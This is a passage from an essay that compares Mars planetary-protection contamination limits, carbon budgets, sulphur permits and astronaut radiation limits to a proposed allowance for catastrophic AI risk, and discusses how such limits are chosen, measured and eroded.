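P_c is the probability of contamination. N₀ is the number of microbes on the craft before cleaning, and R is the fraction left afterwards. The next three factors are the chances that a microbe survives the flight, that the craft hits the surface, and that the microbe gets out of it. P_g is the chance that the microbe then grows on Mars.

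Engineers could count microbes on a sample of surfaces and test how materials broke on impact. But they had little evidence about P_g, and estimates of it varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. The table divides the Viking allocation of 1 in 10,000 by several values of P_g. The first value is Sagan and Coleman's. The others come from the Space Science Board, which advised NASA, and from a 1978 report by the US National Research Council.

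| Estimate | Chance that a released microbe grows | Microbes a lander may release |
|---|---|---|
| Sagan and Coleman | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
| Space Science Board, 1970 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1978, polar caps | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |
| 1978, below the surface elsewhere | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 |
| 1978, surface elsewhere | 1 in 10 billion | 1,000,000 |

The limit on contamination is the same in every row, but a lander has to be almost perfectly sterile under the first estimate and hardly needs sterilizing under the last. The standard for Viking allowed about 300,000 bacterial spores on a lander's surfaces before heat treatment and about 30 afterwards. At the lowest estimate, an unheated lander that released all 300,000 spores would carry a risk of 3 in 100,000, well within its allocation.

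Some of this change came from evidence. The Viking landers found no organic matter in the soil, and the cold, dry surface looked more hostile than people had hoped. But the numbers also had to satisfy a procedure. For the outer planets, the Space Science Board proposed a chance of growth below 1 in 100 trillion, and Barengoltz and colleagues say it did so only to let NASA demonstrate compliance mathematically. With that value, even a craft carrying a hundred times the usual number of microbes would not exceed any existing allocation. The same advisers strongly condemned assigning probabilities to things about which so little was known.

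Even the microbe count was uncertain. Inspectors counted what grew in laboratory dishes, and the National Academies note that culture methods can miss up to 99 percent of the microbes in a population. If the true number on the unheated lander were a hundred times the count and the uncounted microbes were equally hardy, the risk would be 3 in 1,000, thirty times the allocation.

Harrison and North (1973), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*, also found that the formula wrongly adds up the microbes' chances of growing as though each faced a separate test. If a lander releases 1,000 microbes, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of growing, the formula gives a risk of 10 percent. But most of the doubt was about Mars itself. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the planet suits every microbe and it otherwise suits none, the risk is 1 in 10,000 whether the lander releases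 one microbe or a million. Sixty such landers would still carry a total risk of at most 1 in 10,000, and no number of them could use up the limit of 1 in 1,000. The coin toss about alignment has the same structure, but with a much higher probability.

Harrison and North thought the truth lay between these extremes, and that only experts' subjective judgement could locate it. They also doubted that even very sophisticated people could directly assess probabilities as small as 1 in 10,000.

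In 1982 NASA proposed replacing the probability limit, and COSPAR agreed in 1984. The new policy sorts missions into categories by destination and type and sets requirements for each, such as assembly in a clean room. AI developers' capability thresholds work in much the same way. Setting the requirements still involves a judgement about risk, though nobody has to state it. As the National Academies point out, anyone who chooses a level of cleanliness to keep the chance of contamination below some value is assuming something about the probability of growth, P_g.

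Single missions still had to meet some probability requirements. Under the policy in force in 2005, a Mars orbiter that had not met a cleanliness standard needed a 99 percent chance of staying in orbit for 20 years after launch and a 95 percent chance of staying there for 50. Nobody added the risks of different missions together. If ten orbiters only just met the 50-year requirement and their risks were independent, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one came down within 50 years of its launch.

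### Was the limit too strict?

While the limit was in force, its critics said it might prevent more science than it protected. The statisticians Steg and Cornell tested this in 1969 with a model of 30 American landers, in *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars*. By then the limit on the probability of a living microbe aboard each lander was 1 in 1,000. Steg and Cornell assumed astronauts would bring microbes to Mars on a date set by politics or money, so any delay for better sterilization would mean fewer robotic missions before the astronauts arrived.

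Their main case assumes a limit of 1 in 1,000 per lander and Sagan and Coleman's 1 percent chance that a microbe contaminates the planet, so thirty landers carry a total risk of 0.03 percent. Tightening the limit to 1 in 10,000 cuts the total by 0.027 points, to 0.003 percent. If the extra work means one fewer mission, and each mission has an 81 percent chance of returning good data, the programme loses on average 2.7 percent of the data that thirty successful missions would return. The tighter limit is worthwhile only if contaminating Mars would be at least about a hundred times as bad as losing all of that data.

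That ratio depends on which data would be lost to the delay. If the delay eliminates the least valuable missions, contamination has to be only about 6 times as bad as losing everything. If it eliminates the most valuable ones, contamination has to be about 750 times as bad. Steg and Cornell concluded that the requirements might be too strict if meeting them forced a delay. Without a delay, stricter sterilization always reduced the expected loss in their model.

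Sagan and colleagues had already put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted looser standards, because contamination would be irreversible and many of the relevant probabilities were uncertain by a factor of 100 or more. They refused to treat a small risk as zero when so much was at stake.

Steg and Cornell's calculation is sound on its assumptions. It shows how bad a person must think contamination is to support COSPAR's limit, but it can't show that COSPAR chose the wrong number. Someone who cares only about data from robotic missions might reject a ratio of a hundred to one, while someone who thinks it would be a grave wrong to destroy the only other life in the solar system might find it too low.

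Levinthal, Lederberg and Sagan (1968), in *Relationship of Planetary Quarantine to Biological Search Strategy*, acknowledged that the standard rested on treating the search for life as the overriding value and on needing as many as 60 missions to complete it. Either could change. If people later wanted to give Mars a breathable atmosphere, for instance, they might introduce specially designed plants, which stray microbes from Earth could harm. That possibility would favour a stricter limit, but the three scientists did not want to adopt one for that reason before anyone had estimated what the possibility was worth.

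An allowance can be calculated, but people first have to choose a value for what is at risk. The calculation of the best total risk for the planner with two decades to consider started from the value of an ordinary decade, and COSPAR's members would similarly have needed a value for an uncontaminated Mars. The calculation is still useful because it lets people argue openly about that choice.

### Limits with something to measure

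A carbon budget also begins with a choice, but more of it can be measured. It is the amount of carbon dioxide that the world can still emit before warming passes a chosen temperature. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments chose to keep warming well below 2°C and to aim for 1.5°C. Warming rises roughly in proportion to total emissions, by about 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes. The UN climate panel estimated in 2021 that the world could emit 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C, or 400 billion for a two-in-three chance. So governments have to choose a probability as well as a temperature. Scientists can then estimate the budget, and countries can estimate their emissions fairly well from the fuel they burn.

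Emission permits need no such step. In 1990 the US Congress capped sulphur dioxide from power plants at about nine million tons a year, and each permit covers one ton. Scientists could inform that decision by studying acid rain, but the cap is a political compromise. Instruments in the smokestacks measure what each plant emits. Companies can save unused permits for later years.

The limit on an astronaut's career exposure to radiation is the closest of the three to an AI risk allowance, because it starts from a probability of death. NASA's limit is a radiation dose of 600 millisieverts, which corresponds to an average 3 percent chance of dying from a cancer caused by the exposure, calculated for a 35-year-old woman. People chose the 3 percent, originally by comparison with the risk of fatal accidents in more dangerous jobs. Instruments measure the dose. The estimate of how dose affects cancer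 risk is uncertain, but it is based on thousands of actual deaths, largely from studies of people who survived the atomic bombs in Japan.

| Limit | What people choose | What they can measure | What they must estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon budget | Temperature and chance of staying below it | Emissions | Warming per tonne |
| Sulphur permits | Tons per year | Emissions | Nothing further, to apply the cap |
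| Astronaut's career dose | 3 percent chance of fatal cancer | Radiation dose | Cancer risk per unit of dose |
| Mars quarantine | 1 in 1,000 chance of contamination | Some of the microbes aboard | Chance of growth on Mars |
| AI risk allowance | For example, 40 percent | Compute, number of training runs | Chance of catastrophe from each |

An AI authority could measure compute as easily as NASA measures radiation. But nobody has studies that relate compute to risk, as the cancer studies do for radiation, and in Gan's scenarios no fixed conversion rate would work.

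NASA also has a better reason than an AI authority to keep deducting past doses from an astronaut's limit. A cancer may appear decades after the flight, so an astronaut who comes home healthy still carries most of the risk. An AI authority's only reason to keep deducting past risks is that it promised to.

### A market in extinction risk

*Risk Contracts*, a 2016 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed treating the risk of human extinction like carbon emissions. Each person would start with a small budget of risk, which they could trade. Anyone who bought enough risk from others could run an experiment that might destroy the world. For each action, people would subtract the probability that it causes disaster from their budget, which could never fall below zero. Anyone who created an intelligent machine would have to give it part of their own budget, and the machine would follow the same rules.

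The example budget in the post is 5 in a trillion per person. If each of the roughly 7.5 billion people then alive had received that much, the total would have been nearly 4 percent. Later in the discussion, the writer suggested 1 in a thousand trillion each, for a total of less than 1 in 100,000. The two examples differ by a factor of 5,000, and nothing in the proposal shows which is better. A commenter asked where such a number could come from, if not from weighing costs and benefits. The writer replied that people would choose it arbitrarily.

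The same commenter objected that nobody can measure a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the world, especially when the danger comes from conflict. It is hard to tell even whether threatening an opponent makes disaster more or less likely. Testing would not help, because it takes about three trillion independent trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the risk per trial is below one in a trillion.

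The writer answered that upper limits are enough. Engineers who add a second circuit to catch errors in the first can calculate how much safer the machine becomes, and rocket designers already use such calculations to decide how many spare components to include. That reply is fair for faults that engineers understand, but it works much less well for unknown dangers. Another commenter pointed to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed despite its elaborate models of risk. The Mars estimates support the sceptics. Experts spent years on the growth of microbes, a far simpler question than the behaviour of advanced AI, and their estimates still changed by a factor of up to ten billion.

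Even with better measurement, the trading rule would leave people with almost nobody to trade with. Before selling, the owner must deduct the chance that the buyer will break the contract, and the contract counts a breach as equivalent to destroying the world. A person with a budget of 5 in a trillion could therefore sell only to someone whose chance of breaking the contract was below 5 in a trillion, and no human is that reliable. The writer thought the scheme suited AI better, because the makers of a new system have some control over whether it will keep its contract.

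Commenters also complained that the scheme subtracts probabilities instead of multiplying survival chances, and that it doesn't refill the budget after a safe outcome. The writer correctly replied that the error from subtracting is negligible when the probabilities are this small.

The proposal does give a good reason for a shared limit. Many people might each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world in return for a huge personal gain. If a thousand of them did so independently, the world would have a 37 percent chance of surviving. A cap on the total risk addresses this problem even if the exact figure is arbitrary, much as a speed limit is useful whether it is 60 or 65.

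### Scarce by decision

Engineers may have to do a lot of work to meet a limit even if people chose it arbitrarily. NASA already required planetary craft to be sterilized before COSPAR set its numbers, and JPL began a large testing programme in 1962. NASA reports that it tested nearly 43,000 electronic parts to find ones that could withstand the heat of sterilization. No battery on the market was good enough, so JPL had new ones developed.

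Permits are scarce in the same way. A power company that would emit one ton more than its permits allow has to buy another permit or clean its smoke, and the permit price reflects the cost of cleaning. The company can't issue its own permits, so for the company they are as limited as coal. An AI developer would be in the same position under an allowance it could not change.

Sceptics can answer that if the government issuing the permits can print more whenever they become expensive, the stock is not fixed for the government and the limit is only a policy. The history of permits partly supports them. Under the 1990 law, a sulphur permit is not a property right, and the government may limit or cancel it. These permits sold for more than $1,500 in late 2005 and for less than a dollar in 2012, partly because they could not be used to comply with newer pollution rules. Europe issued too many carbon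 permits for 2005 to 2007 and did not let companies carry them into 2008. By the end of 2007 they were almost worthless, while permits for the following year cost around €20.

If companies doubt that the limit will hold, it restrains them less even before anyone changes it. Suppose a hundredth of a unit of log stock will be worth $200 million next year if the authority keeps its allowance at 40 percent, and nothing if the authority raises it enough to meet all demand. A company that sees a 30 percent chance of such an increase should value that hundredth at $140 million today, ignoring interest. It would then turn down a safety measure that saves a hundredth of a unit for $170 million, which it would buy under a firm limit. The company takes more risk now because it might be allowed more later, and its extra demand makes the increase harder to refuse.

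A vote can enlarge a risk allowance, and a high price for risk gives companies a reason to lobby for one. New discoveries can enlarge an oil reserve too, but high oil prices can't create more oil in the ground. Raising the limit from 40 to 50 percent adds 0.182 to the log stock, an increase of 36 percent. Companies that had used up the original allowance could then take a further 16.7 percent risk.

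How scarce an allowance is depends on how hard its limit is to change. If raising the limit would take a new law, a public vote or the consent of other countries, companies have good reason to plan as if it will hold. The sceptics are right only about an authority that can raise its limit at will.

A law that makes an AI risk allowance hard to raise would also have to specify who may lower a risk estimate, and on what evidence. The 1 in 1,000 limit for Mars stayed in place until 1984, but by then falling estimates of P_g had made it irrelevant for most missions. NASA was responsible for both the missions and the official who approved the values used in the calculations, and by 1981 new projects were often negotiating special values and asking for waivers. An AI authority could similarly keep its allowance at 40 percent for decades, yet let companies take far more risk by halving its estimates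 whenever the allowance was nearly used up.
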